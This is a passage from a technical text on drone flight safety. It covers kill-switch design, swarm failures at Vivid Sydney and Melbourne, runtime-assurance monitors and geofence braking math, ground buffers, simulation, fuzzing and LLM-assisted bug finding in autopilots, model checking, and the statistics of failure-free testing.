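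The stop also has to act on the motors independently of the flight controller. The Airspeeder's kill switch cut power to the flight controller, while the main battery supplied the electronic speed controllers that drove the motors. Williams points out that the speed controllers might have kept following their last instruction after the flight controller lost power, though he calls this speculation because the AAIB's report does not describe how they would have behaved. A designer can avoid this uncertainty by making the stop cut the motors' own power supply or trigger a dedicated shutdown input on each speed controller, and then testing it with the motors running.

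### When one cause reaches many aircraft

Drones with separate processors, batteries and sensors can still fail together if they depend on the same surroundings. On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell during the light show at the Vivid Sydney festival, from a fleet that SBS News put at around 1,000. If each drone independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the operator could expect to lose about one. Losing 89 is so unlikely under that assumption that the failures almost certainly shared a cause.

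SkyMagic, the operator, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after takeoff. According to its statement, which appears in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the change left some drones with less accurate positions, and they started failsafe landings. The pilots then ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the problem and brought the unaffected drones home.

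Investigators have not confirmed this account. The ATSB (2026) has published no findings and expects to complete its investigation in the last quarter of the year. It lists the accident under "datalink" as well as "collision with terrain", but these categories are not findings about the cause. SkyMagic's explanation also does not show why the change affected 89 drones and not the rest.

If the company is right, the failsafe worked as intended on each drone, but a landing that may suit one drone carries more risk when 89 start it over a harbour lined with people. Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge. A Vivid Sydney spokesperson told SBS News that, as far as they knew, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. Designers of drone fleets therefore need to test what happens when many drones start the same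 fallback at once.

Investigators have finished examining an earlier and larger loss, in which an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 and lost 427 of them in the water. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) found that wind had pushed the drones out of position. The wind over the show area was more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so many collided.

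The pilot ordered the fleet to hold position, but the first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive the command. The second attempt, five seconds later, reached every drone that still had a link, but the drones did not have enough thrust to hold position against the wind. Less than a minute later, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. Some were in hold mode, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were. The wind had made all three fallbacks unreliable at the same time.

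The ATSB did not attribute the accident to a software fault. The pilot had measured the wind only at ground level, was overloaded and probably felt pressure to go ahead with the show. The ground station displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot did not know this and the software had no alarm for it. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add one. An alarm in the first seconds, while the drones were still above the launch site, would have given the pilot a reason to land them before they moved into stronger wind.

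### Runtime assurance

A drone can fly towards a hazard even when all its parts are working and its heartbeat signals are arriving on time. Runtime assurance addresses this by having a simple, well-checked monitor take control from complex software when a safety limit is near. The computer scientist Lui Sha described one version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He cited the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

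Simplex has three essential parts. A monitor watches the state of the aircraft, a switching rule determines which controller commands the motors, and a fallback controller can bring the aircraft to safety. Engineers have to show that the switch always happens early enough for the fallback controller to recover the aircraft, and that the fallback controller then does so. They do not have to prove that the complex software is correct.

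The standards organisation ASTM International adopted this approach for drones in F3269, first published in 2017. The standard describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions placed around a complex function that nobody has assured to the usual level, such as a route planner that works well in trials but is too complicated to check completely.

A geofence shows how to derive a switching rule. Suppose that a drone is flying straight towards the boundary at speed v, and that a time t passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. During that time the drone travels vt. It then slows down at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The fallback controller must therefore take over when the distance to the boundary has fallen to

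vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone covers 20 metres before it starts braking and 40 metres while it brakes, so it has to begin the manoeuvre 60 metres from the fence. At 40 metres per second it would need 200 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The drone may come closer to the fence than 60 metres, but the rule lowers its permitted speed as it approaches. At 10 metres, it may still fly towards the fence at about 6 metres per second. A survey drone can therefore cover nearly the whole site if it slows down near the edges.

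The values for t and a should reflect bad conditions. The delay t includes the time between measurements, the time to process them and the time the drone takes to tilt. A tailwind reduces the deceleration a. If the deceleration in the example were only 3 metres per second squared, the drone would need about 87 metres to stop, and a monitor that switched 60 metres from the fence would let it cross by about 27 metres.

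Designers need a separate rule for handing control back to the complex software. If it regained control as soon as the drone was just beyond the minimum distance from the fence, it could turn the drone towards the fence again, and the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Requiring a greater distance before handing control back prevents this. After an unexplained approach to the fence, it may be safer not to hand control back until the drone has landed.

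The monitor cannot protect against a bad position estimate if it uses the same estimate as the autopilot. Suppose the estimate places the drone 70 metres further inside the fence than it really is. When the monitor calculates that 60 metres remain, the drone is already 10 metres outside, and it stops 70 metres outside. If the estimate has frozen, the monitor may never act. A fallback controller that uses the same estimate may work correctly and still hold the drone in the wrong place.

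A second satellite receiver would reveal a defect in the first, but interference could affect both. A camera, a radar on the ground or a calculation from the motion sensors provides a more independent check, although errors in the calculation grow quickly. When two sources disagree, the monitor may be unable to determine which is right. It can still trigger an action that needs neither source, such as a straight descent, or alert a person who can see the drone.

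### How much empty ground a termination needs

The ground buffer is the strip kept clear between the flying area and the nearest people. It has to cover both the distance the drone flies while someone reacts and the distance it travels forward as it falls.

The AAIB calculated how long the person with the kill switch had to react at the Goodwood display, where the aircraft was supposed to stay below 20 metres and fly no faster than 11 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, the time to fall from a height h is √(2h/g), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A fall from 20 metres would take 2.02 seconds, during which the aircraft would travel 22 metres horizontally at 11 metres per second. The buffer was 45 metres wide, so the person had to use the kill switch within the first 23 metres, which the aircraft would cross in 2.1 seconds.

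The viewing platform was 30 metres beyond the buffer. The first two rows of the table below come from the AAIB. The second uses the maximum display speed in the operator's documents, which was higher than the regulator allowed. The third applies the same method to 25 metres per second, a speed the pilot reached on the day.

| Speed (m/s) | Ground covered while falling 20 m | Time to react and stay inside the 45 m buffer | Time to react before the aircraft could reach the platform, 75 m away |
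|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 m | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 | 34 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 | 50 m | None | 1.0 s |

European guidance issued later in 2019 assumes a reaction time of two seconds. With that delay, the buffer was just wide enough at 11 metres per second and far too narrow at the higher speeds. An automatic stop that acted within 0.2 seconds would have made the same buffer wide enough at about 20 metres per second, if the designers could trust it not to act wrongly.

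The calculation also assumes that the aircraft is flying level. If it were climbing at 10 metres per second, roughly the rate of the Airspeeder's runaway climb, it would keep rising briefly after losing power at 20 metres and take about 3.3 seconds to reach the ground, leaving at most 0.8 seconds to react. Wind could carry it further. The regulator considered the operator's calculations too simple to use as justification in the safety documents because they left out aerodynamics, control response and the environment.

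A buffer protects people only if it is in the right place. The Goodwood plan used an aerial image from 2015, but the aerodrome had since narrowed the runway by 15 metres, so the runway's edge was not where the plan showed it. A similar mistake contributed to a serious injury at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB's final report found that the show's flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of position and closer to the spectators. The pilot had not updated the geofence before takeoff, which left a smaller buffer than the company's standards required.

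The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show. One of them crossed the geofence and hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 miles per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery. The news account describes human errors and mentions no software fault. A separate monitor would not have corrected the misplaced boundary if the crew had given it the same coordinates. The company now has someone independently verify each show's settings before locking them.

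### A termination that worked

On 11 December 2025, a crew was testing an experimental fixed-wing drone over the military training area on Salisbury Plain, in southern England. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the drone flew on through its geofence. The crew tried to restore accurate navigation but could not. Once they had confirmed the drone was not over a populated area, the operator at the ground station triggered flight termination. The drone descended vertically and hit the ground. The crash destroyed it but hurt nobody.

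The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) relies on a report form from the pilot and on the operator's own investigation. The operator traced the loss of control to a fault in the navigation module it was testing, but could not establish whether the fault was in the hardware or the software. The module navigated by camera and also contained the logic for switching to the drone's other sources of position, such as satellite positioning. When the module failed, the drone could not switch to them, and without a usable position the geofence could not contain it.

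The termination system still worked because it did not need the navigation module. The AAIB does not describe which radio, processor or power supply it used, so its success on this flight does not show how independent it was of the rest of the aircraft. A person also had to confirm what was below the drone before using it, while the drone's navigation was unreliable.

The operator has since moved the logic for switching position sources into the flight control system and added a clear alert for faulty position data. It also concluded that crews need a clearer preflight briefing on termination.

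## Searching for faults in simulation and in the code

The navigation module failed over Salisbury Plain during a test flight above empty ground. A simulator is an even safer place to find such a fault because a crash there does no damage, and engineers can repeat it. A team can begin by simulating ordinary flights, then have a program generate thousands of unusual ones. It can reserve exhaustive checks and proofs for small pieces of code that must not fail.

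### Flying the real code in a simulated world

In software-in-the-loop simulation, the autopilot's own code runs on an ordinary computer and flies a drone that exists only as equations. In the set-up that Taylor and colleagues built for Avis, this cycle repeats every simulated millisecond:

1. The simulator calculates what the drone's sensors would measure at its present position and speed.
2. The autopilot reads those values through substitute sensor drivers and calculates its motor commands, as it would in flight.
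3. The simulator works out how the commands would move the drone.

Apart from the drivers, the code run in this kind of simulation is almost the same as on a real aircraft. ArduPilot's *Simulation* recommends this method to most users, who can try out a new setting or practise with a ground station without drone hardware.

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, investigated how many faults a simulator could reveal. They expected that it could not reveal most of them. From 29,081 recorded changes to ArduPilot's code, they identified 228 that fixed bugs in its software for copters, planes and ground vehicles. They worked out what would trigger each bug, mainly by reading the fix and its description.

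| What the bug needs | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Events that happen at the same time | 13 |
| Wind, obstacles or other conditions around the vehicle | 22 |
| Particular build options or settings | 81 |

At least 183 of the bugs, or 80%, required nothing listed in the first three rows. In one of them, a single order to release the parachute made a disarmed copter arm itself and spin a motor, because a line of code was missing.

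These historical figures cover one autopilot and do not show that a simulator would reveal 80% of the faults that crews meet in the field. Timperley and colleagues often could not tell whether someone had found a bug in flight or in a simulator. Simple bugs may also be over-represented because they are easier to report and fix. Only ten of the bugs appeared during failsafes and recovery, but people rarely use those functions, so faults in them may have gone unreported.

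A simulator also reproduces only the physics that its programmers put into it. A simulated Stalker could hover for hours if they had left out the heat in its power cable. The simulation would also lack the electrical noise that stopped the AR5's engines and the phones in the audience at Goodwood, unless the programmers had added them.

Simulation with the real hardware closes part of this gap. The autopilot runs on the drone's own flight controller, while a computer supplies the sensor readings and receives the motor commands. This can reveal a processor that is too slow or has too little memory. One of the ten hardware bugs in the 2018 study appeared only on boards with little memory. But each test occupies a physical board, so a team can run far fewer tests. The sensor readings are still artificial, and a loose connector or a badly placed antenna will not show up unless that part is on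 the test bench.

### Writing a rule for a correct pause

A simulated flight is useful only if there is a way to detect whether it went wrong. Timperley and colleagues judged that six of the 228 bugs crashed the program or were likely to, while 205 changed the vehicle's behaviour. Most tests therefore need an oracle that describes correct behaviour.

Monitors based on general rules about flying can miss a disobeyed command. The monitor that Han and colleagues used to detect bad settings raises an alarm when a drone is more than 10 metres from its planned path for more than ten readings in a row. With the PX4 pause flaw, the drone continues along its planned path, so it does not trigger this alarm. Another of their rules treats a drone as stuck if it stays almost still for more than six readings. That suits a mission without pauses, but it would raise a false alarm when a drone obeyed a pause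 command.

A pause needs its own rule. Suppose a team decides that after the drone accepts a pause command, its ground speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within five seconds. In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about events and deadlines, this becomes:

□(accepted → ◇[0,5] v < 0.5)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", and the diamond with its brackets means "at some moment in the next 0 to 5 seconds". The speed v should come from the simulator, not from the autopilot's own estimate, because a frozen estimate could show the drone as stationary while it is still flying.

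The next table applies the rule to drones that brake at 3 metres per second squared.

| After the pause command | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone at 12 m/s accepts it and brakes normally | Pass | Yes |
| The PX4 flaw sends the drone on towards a distant waypoint at 12 m/s | Fail | Yes |
| The same flaw occurs with the waypoint 35 m ahead, and the drone stops there | Pass | No, it missed the fault |
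| The drone slows almost to a standstill, then speeds up again | Pass | No, it missed the fault |
| The drone cuts its motors at 60 m and is lying on the ground 3.5 seconds later | Pass | No, it missed the fault |
| The drone never accepts the command | Pass | No, it missed the fault |
| A drone at 20 m/s brakes correctly, which takes over six seconds | Fail | No, this is a false alarm |
| A fixed-wing drone circles as it should | Fail | No, this is a false alarm |

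A stricter rule catches more of these faults. Let d be the drone's horizontal distance from the point where it accepted the command, and c the change in its height since then:

□(accepted → ◇[0,5] □[0,10] (v < 0.5 ∧ d < 30 ∧ |c| < 2))

Within five seconds, the drone must now be nearly still, less than 30 metres from where it accepted the pause and within two metres of its original height. It must then meet all three conditions for ten seconds. The 30-metre limit allows 24 metres for braking from 12 metres per second and 6 metres for a reaction time of half a second. This version catches a drone that stops at the waypoint 35 metres ahead, one that speeds up again and one that falls.

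The stricter rule still passes a drone that never accepts the command, so the team needs another rule, such as requiring the drone to acknowledge every valid pause within one second. The deadline for stopping should also depend on the drone's speed, and fixed-wing aircraft need a rule about the size of the circle they fly while paused. If the test script resumes the mission during the ten seconds, the stricter rule will fail a drone that is obeying its commands. Each correction adds a detail that somebody can get wrong, so it is worth testing the oracle on recorded flights that people have already judged.

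### Letting a program look for violations

Once a team has an oracle, a computer can generate the test flights by fuzzing. A fuzzer tries large numbers of inputs, at random or with some guidance, and records those that cause a failure. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuzzer that searches for violations of written safety rules.

Kim and colleagues took the rules from the manuals and code comments of PX4, ArduPilot and a third autopilot, Paparazzi. ArduPilot's documentation, for instance, says a parachute may be released only if the motors are armed, the drone is not in either of two acrobatic modes, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum height. The researchers turned this into a formula that requires all four conditions to hold whenever the parachute opens. In all, they wrote 56 such rules in about 13 hours.

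The fuzzer, PGFuzz, then selects which inputs to vary. The version of ArduPilot it tested had 1,140 settings, 58 user commands and 168 environmental factors, far too many to combine at random, so PGFuzz narrows them down separately for each rule. It traces through the code to find which settings affect the quantities in the rule, and it tries commands and environmental factors in the simulator to see which measurements they change. For the parachute rule, it keeps inputs such as wind speed and throttle, which affect height.

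The search then repeats these steps:

1. PGFuzz picks one of the remaining inputs at random and gives it a value.
2. It sends the input to the simulated drone, collects the resulting measurements and filters out noise.
3. It calculates how far the drone is from breaking the rule. A negative distance means that the drone has broken it.
4. If the change brought the drone closer to a violation, PGFuzz uses the same value when it next picks that input.

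After a violation, it removes inputs one by one to find a short sequence that still causes the failure, which makes the fault easier to locate.

The same idea can be applied to the simple pause rule by defining the distance as 0.5 minus the drone's lowest speed, in metres per second, during the five seconds. A drone that slows to 0.1 metres per second has a distance of 0.4. If a tailwind raises its lowest speed to 0.4, the distance shrinks to 0.1, which guides the search to keep the wind and look for something else that weakens the braking. With the PX4 pause flaw, the distance might stay at 0.4 on flight after flight and then drop to −11.5 when the timing goes wrong, with no earlier change to guide the search.

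In 48 hours PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in the three autopilots. Developers had confirmed 106 of them and fixed nine by the time the paper appeared. One bug was in the parachute code, which did not properly check three of the four conditions for release, so a drone could release its parachute while climbing and then crash. Kim and colleagues judged that earlier tools could not have found 128 of the bugs. The counts are out of date, since they describe the autopilots of about 2020.

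PGFuzz can only find violations of written rules, and some of its rules contain limits measured on the software under test. One rule requires a drone in brake mode to stop within a certain time, but the documentation gave no figure, so PGFuzz measured the stopping time in 100 simulated trials and adopted the longest, 12.7 seconds. This prevents false alarms, but a drone that flew on at 12 metres per second for ten seconds, covering 120 metres, could still pass. If a fault had already slowed some of the trials, the limit would accept that delay as correct behaviour. A time limit for a safety rule should be based on the space available for stopping.

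Fuzzers also differ in the inputs they cover. *HIFuzz* (2023) points out that LGDFuzzer, a tool that searches for bad combinations of settings, did not consider human actions. A search that leaves out human actions would miss errors like that of the pilot of the jet in Queensland, who moved a mode switch one click too few.

### Impossible Mission Finder

Writing a formula for every command takes time and detailed knowledge of the autopilot. *SAFLITE* (2024) describes an attempt to use rules written in ordinary language instead. People still have to supply the rule, but a language model then uses it and the drone's current state to judge whether a proposed test is likely to cause a violation or a crash.

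Liang and colleagues went further with Impossible Mission Finder, the system that found the pause flaw. Its language models propose the faults and also specify what would count as evidence for each one. In a preliminary trial, the researchers tested four models on the code behind the home-altitude fault. None of them found the fault when given the complete source files. The strongest, GPT-5.4, found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant fragments, which the researchers had selected by hand.

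The system therefore first prepares such fragments automatically. For each MAVLink command, an analysis program starts where the autopilot receives the command and traces the data forward through every function they affect. This produces a program slice, the small part of the code that matters for that command. In PX4 the tracing often stops where one module publishes a message and others subscribe to it, so the program links publishers to subscribers by message name. A command can also enter the autopilot in several ways, such as directly from a ground station or as a step in a mission, and the system merges the slices for each.

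Three language-model agents, programs that can use software tools as well as produce text, then take over:

1. The auditor reads the slices and proposes a fault, such as "after a pause, the target may remain at the next waypoint". It can ask which variables two commands share and open other parts of the code.
2. The tester writes a test for that fault, using functions that imitate a ground station. A language model checks that the test matches the proposal before the test runs in the simulator.
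3. The log analyser reads the flight log and decides whether the predicted failure occurred. It skips long stretches in which nothing relevant changes, which cuts the number of calls to its language model by 97%.

The auditor's proposal thus serves as the oracle for a single test. To measure how much the proposal helps, Liang and colleagues gave the log analyser 50 logs, 25 of which contained a flaw. The analyser recognised 19 of the flaws and raised three false alarms with the proposal, compared with 18 flaws and 11 false alarms without it. Dronlomaly, an older tool that learns normal patterns of speed and acceleration, recognised four flaws and raised 15 false alarms.

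On the full search, most of the auditor's proposals did not survive.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor proposes faults | | 428 |
| A filter removes those that need hardware missing from the simulator | 235 | 193 |
| The log analyser rejects those whose predicted failure it does not find | 46 | 147 |
| Two experts check the rest by hand and remove false alarms | 40 | 107 |
| The researchers merge duplicates | 2 | 105 |

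About 27% of the faults the system reported were false alarms. In some cases it misread the protocol and treated a valid special value as an error. In others it overlooked a check elsewhere in the code or combined steps that could never occur in the same mode.

The system probably also discarded real faults. In the trial with 50 logs, the analyser missed six of 25 flaws, even though it had previously helped to confirm the cases they came from. Some of the 46 rejected proposals may therefore have been correct. The 235 proposals that needed cameras, grippers or other equipment remain untested. They make up more than half of all proposals, while 4% of the bugs in the 2018 study needed hardware. These figures do not contradict each other, because the 235 proposals are unconfirmed guesses and cover many commands for attached equipment.

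Of the confirmed faults, 11 were departures from the MAVLink specification, and eight were failures to apply a safeguard properly. PX4 accepts a circular boundary with a negative radius, which can leave the drone with no permitted area at all. ArduPilot accepts a negative number of repetitions for moving a servo (a small motor that drives a part such as a control surface) and may read it as a very large number. It can also carry out a debugging command that halts the flight controller, even when the sender addressed it to another device on board.

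The slices seem to help more with PX4 than with ArduPilot. In a comparison on selected groups of commands, the auditor proposed 28 faults in PX4 with the slices and 17 without them. In ArduPilot, where modules mostly call one another directly, it proposed 23 with the slices and 22 without. These proposals were unconfirmed, so the comparison does not show how many more real faults the slices revealed.

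Liang and colleagues do not report how much money or computing time the search took, and two experts still had to check 147 reports. They also give no responses from the developers of PX4 or ArduPilot. The researchers confirmed the 105 bugs themselves by checking the logs and the reasoning, whereas developers confirmed 106 of the bugs that PGFuzz found. A developer might regard some of the 105 as harmless or intended. Anyone with the same version of the autopilot can check the results by running the tests that the system produces.

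### Making sensors fail at a change of mode

Impossible Mission Finder does not cover faults in sensor drivers or low-level controllers. Avis, a tool by Taylor and colleagues, searches for flights in which the autopilot mishandles a failed sensor. Seven sensors can fail in 127 different combinations, and an autopilot reads its sensors at least 1,000 times a second, so there are more than 100,000 possible tests for each second of flight.

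Avis relies on the observation that a sensor failure usually has much the same effect at any moment within one mode, because the same code is running. A failure near a change of mode is more likely to meet code that makes the wrong assumption. Avis searches in this order:

1. It flies the mission without failures and records when the mode changes.
2. It repeats the mission, making one combination of sensors fail at a change of mode. It tries each combination at each change.
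3. If the drone copes, Avis records the mode changes in that flight and later adds further failures there. This lets it find faults that need two failures at different times.
4. It gradually moves on to the moments after each change.

Avis also skips tests that are unlikely to add anything. If one failed sensor already causes a crash at a certain moment, Avis does not add a second failure at that moment. It treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which reduces the checks for three compasses from 21 to five.

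To judge a flight, Avis checks for collisions and for an autopilot program that has stopped running. It also compares the drone's position, acceleration and mode with those in several flights without sensor failures. If the drone differs from all of those flights by more than they ever differ from each other, Avis reports a problem, unless the drone has entered a permitted safe mode such as return. This comparison needs no written rule for each command, but it treats any fault in the flights without sensor failures as correct behaviour.

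Taylor and colleagues compared Avis with random failures and with Bayesian fault injection, which uses a statistical model to predict where a failure will do harm. They also built an improved Bayesian version that used Avis's search order. Each method ran for two hours on each of two simple missions. Avis found 165 unsafe situations, the improved Bayesian method 70, random failures five and the original Bayesian method two. The paper's headline claim that Avis was 2.4 times as efficient is based on the comparison with the improved Bayesian method.

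Most of the advantage came from takeoff and landing, where Avis found 84 unsafe situations and the improved Bayesian method found five. These phases are short, so a search spread over the whole flight rarely reaches them. The landing crash described earlier could occur only in the last four seconds of an 80-second flight. Avis found it within an hour. Taylor and colleagues calculated that testing random failures would take nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of finding it.

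The 165 situations came from ten previously unknown bugs, two of which developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. The researchers also put five old bugs back into the code. Avis found each of them within 21 simulated flights, while the improved Bayesian method found two. One of the five made the drone fly away only if both satellite positioning and the battery sensor failed, and the Bayesian model had no examples of joint failures to learn from.

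These results are from 2021 and cover autopilot versions that were already about two years old. Avis's developers ran the comparison themselves. Two hours is also a short time for a method that needed about ten seconds to assess each possible failure. Avis may still be the better starting point, but a longer search could change the ratio.

Avis simulates only sensors that stop working, report the failure and never recover. The lidar on Amazon's MK30 kept working and gave a wrong height, so Avis would not have produced that failure. A team can extend the method by making a sensor freeze, drift or jump at each change of mode, although this adds many tests. Avis's two missions also had no wind or obstacles.

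### Model checking

Taylor and colleagues call Avis a model checker because it searches systematically, but it runs out of time long before it has tried every possibility. A traditional model checker works on a simplified description of the software, which can be small enough for the checker to explore every reachable state.

Here is such a description of a pause, much simpler than PX4's real code. The commander first tells the navigator that a pause has arrived and then writes "hold" into the shared status. Once told, the navigator reads the status and then sets a target to match. The two modules run independently, so their steps can occur in three orders:

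| Order of steps | Final mode | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Tell, write, read, set | Hold | Stopping point |
| Tell, read, write, set | Hold | Next waypoint |
| Tell, read, set, write | Hold | Next waypoint |

The team uses the model checker to find out whether the drone can ever end up in hold mode with the waypoint as its target. The checker tries all three orders and returns one of the bad ones as a counterexample. Two of the three orders are bad, but the pause may fail far less often than two times in three, because the real timing may make those orders very rare. Ordinary tests can therefore miss them, which is why an exhaustive check is useful.

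If a programmer reverses the commander's steps, so that it writes "hold" before notifying the navigator, the only possible order is write, notify, read, set. That order ends with the correct target, so the checker has shown that this fault cannot occur in the model.

The number of orders in which modules can run their steps grows very quickly. Two modules with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such modules in more than five trillion. Model checkers save work by treating different orders that lead to the same state as one, but a complete autopilot is still far too large to check. Engineers have to model only part of it and leave out details, any of which may contain the fault. If a module missing from the model can also change the shared status, the real drone may still miss a pause.

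### What a proof covers

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible speed or sensor value, which no number of test flights can do. In the tailsitter fault, rounding pushed a number just above 1 before the software took its inverse cosine. An analysis program can calculate the range of values that each variable might have, so it would find that this number could exceed 1 and report the line as unsafe. If the programmer then limits the number to between −1 and 1, the program can prove that the calculation always returns an angle.

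But the proof establishes only that the calculation returns a number, which was the stated property, and not that the angle is correct. Similarly, it could be proved for the flawed PX4 pause that the drone enters hold mode after every pause command, because the mode does change. To rule out that flaw, the team would have to prove something about the target or the drone's movement.

Every proof also rests on assumptions. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. They assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler correctly translated the code for the processor. A proof about a drone's movement needs further assumptions, such as a maximum wind speed, a minimum braking force and a limit on the error in the position estimate.

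Assumptions about sensors are often the weakest of these. Suppose Amazon had proved that the MK30's software stops the propellers only after it registers a landing. By the published account, both drones that fell at Pendleton satisfied that property. The proof would have rested on the false assumption that a drone is on the ground whenever its software registers a landing. A useful proof would have to account for lidar errors, and it would fail until the designers added another source of evidence that the drone had landed.

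Proof is most useful for small programs with a clear task, such as a geofence monitor or a separate stop device. Teams can then test the proof's assumptions in simulated and real flights, for instance by measuring how hard the drone brakes in a tailwind and how long its position estimate takes to recover from a bad reading.

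## How much testing can prove about rare failures

A complete autopilot is too large to prove correct, so people also judge it by its record, such as how long it has flown or how many stop commands it has obeyed without a failure. Probability theory limits what a clean record can prove. A small fleet can rule out frequent failures in a few days, but it would need thousands of years to show that failures are as rare as aviation requires for its most critical systems.

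### Hours without a failure

If a drone's software failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per flying hour, the probability of flying n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). A drone that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 90% chance of flying 100 hours without a failure, so a failure-free test of that length hardly distinguishes it from a much more reliable drone. Its chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure is only 5%.

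To turn a clean run into a bound, a tester finds the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound. A drone with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. That does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 drones flying 8 hours a day |
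|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 375 days |
| 0.000000001 (one in a billion) | 3 billion | About 10,000 years |

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. For a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, it doubles the formula's result as a safety factor and gets 844 million failure-free miles.

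### Counting stop commands

For a command that crews rarely use, the number of times it has been sent is better evidence of reliability than the number of hours flown. If each command fails with probability p, the chance that n in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% after 299 commands when p is 1 in 100, and after 2,995 when p is 1 in 1,000. At one command a minute, 299 successes take about five hours and 2,995 take about 50.

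If one command fails, the tester has to find the failure rate at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%. If m is the expected number of failures, then e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74 instead of 3.

| Failures in the test | Upper bound on the hourly rate | Hours to rule out 0.00001 per hour | Commands to rule out 1 in 100 | Commands to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 | 299 | 2,995 |
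| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 | 628 | 6,294 |

A team that planned 299 commands and saw one fail can therefore claim only that at most about 1.6 in 100 fail. If the team would also have accepted 299 commands with no failures, extending the test to 473 and using the second row gives the drone two chances to pass. A drone that really fails on 1 command in 100 would then pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

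It is better to choose the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. If the team runs 299 tests and allows no failures, a very good drone that loses only 1 command in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of failing through bad luck. If the team plans 473 tests and allows one failure, that chance drops to 8%, and the protection against accepting a bad drone stays the same.

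### A command lost during one millisecond

Suppose the autopilot loses a stop command only if the command arrives during one millisecond of each second, perhaps because two modules are exchanging data then. A randomly timed command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in this window. The probability that 100 such commands all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so an engineer who tests the command 100 times will probably not see the fault.

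An engineer who has read the code may suspect a particular part of the cycle and aim the tests at it.

| When the 100 commands arrive | Chance that each hits the window | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| At random over the whole second | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| At random in a 100 ms interval around the window | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| At random in a 20 ms interval around the window | 1 in 20 | 0.6% |
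| In an interval that does not contain the window | None | 100% |

Moving the command through the 20 ms interval in half-millisecond steps would work even better, because one of the 40 tests is certain to hit the window. This requires precise timing, and a radio link can delay messages by varying amounts and push them outside the interval. The tester would therefore have to release the command on board or in a simulator that reproduces the autopilot's timing.

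The last row of the table shows the risk of aiming tests. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares aimed and random tests of self-driving cars. In its simplest model, the software has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in ordinary use, and the developers repair it perfectly if a test reveals it. The expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ after t random tests and q(1 − d)ᵗ after t aimed tests, where d is the probability that each aimed test finds the fault. Aiming is better only when d is greater than q. In the example above, where q is 0.001, the expected failure probability after 100 random tests and any repair is still about 0.0009, but after 100 tests in the 20 ms interval it is about 0.000006.

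Spreading tests evenly over many intervals does not have the same effect. If the engineer divides the second into 50 intervals of 20 ms and sends two commands in each, only two of the 100 commands fall in the interval that contains the fault, and the chance of missing it is again 90%. Spreading tests evenly does help when the dangerous conditions are rare in normal use, because those conditions then get more tests than they would by chance.

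The results of aimed tests also need correcting before they can support a claim about normal use. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the overall failure probability is the sum of the probabilities in each region, weighted by how often real use falls there. Suppose the team repairs the fault and then sends 299 randomly timed commands into the 20 ms interval without a failure. The team can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of commands there will fail. Since the interval is 2% of each second, it adds at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the overall probability. To claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 commands overall, the team still needs about 3,700 tests without a failure in the rest of the second, or a proof that the autopilot cannot lose a command there. If it relies on tests for both parts, its confidence that both 95% bounds hold could be as low as 90%.

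### The argument that testing cannot reach one in a billion

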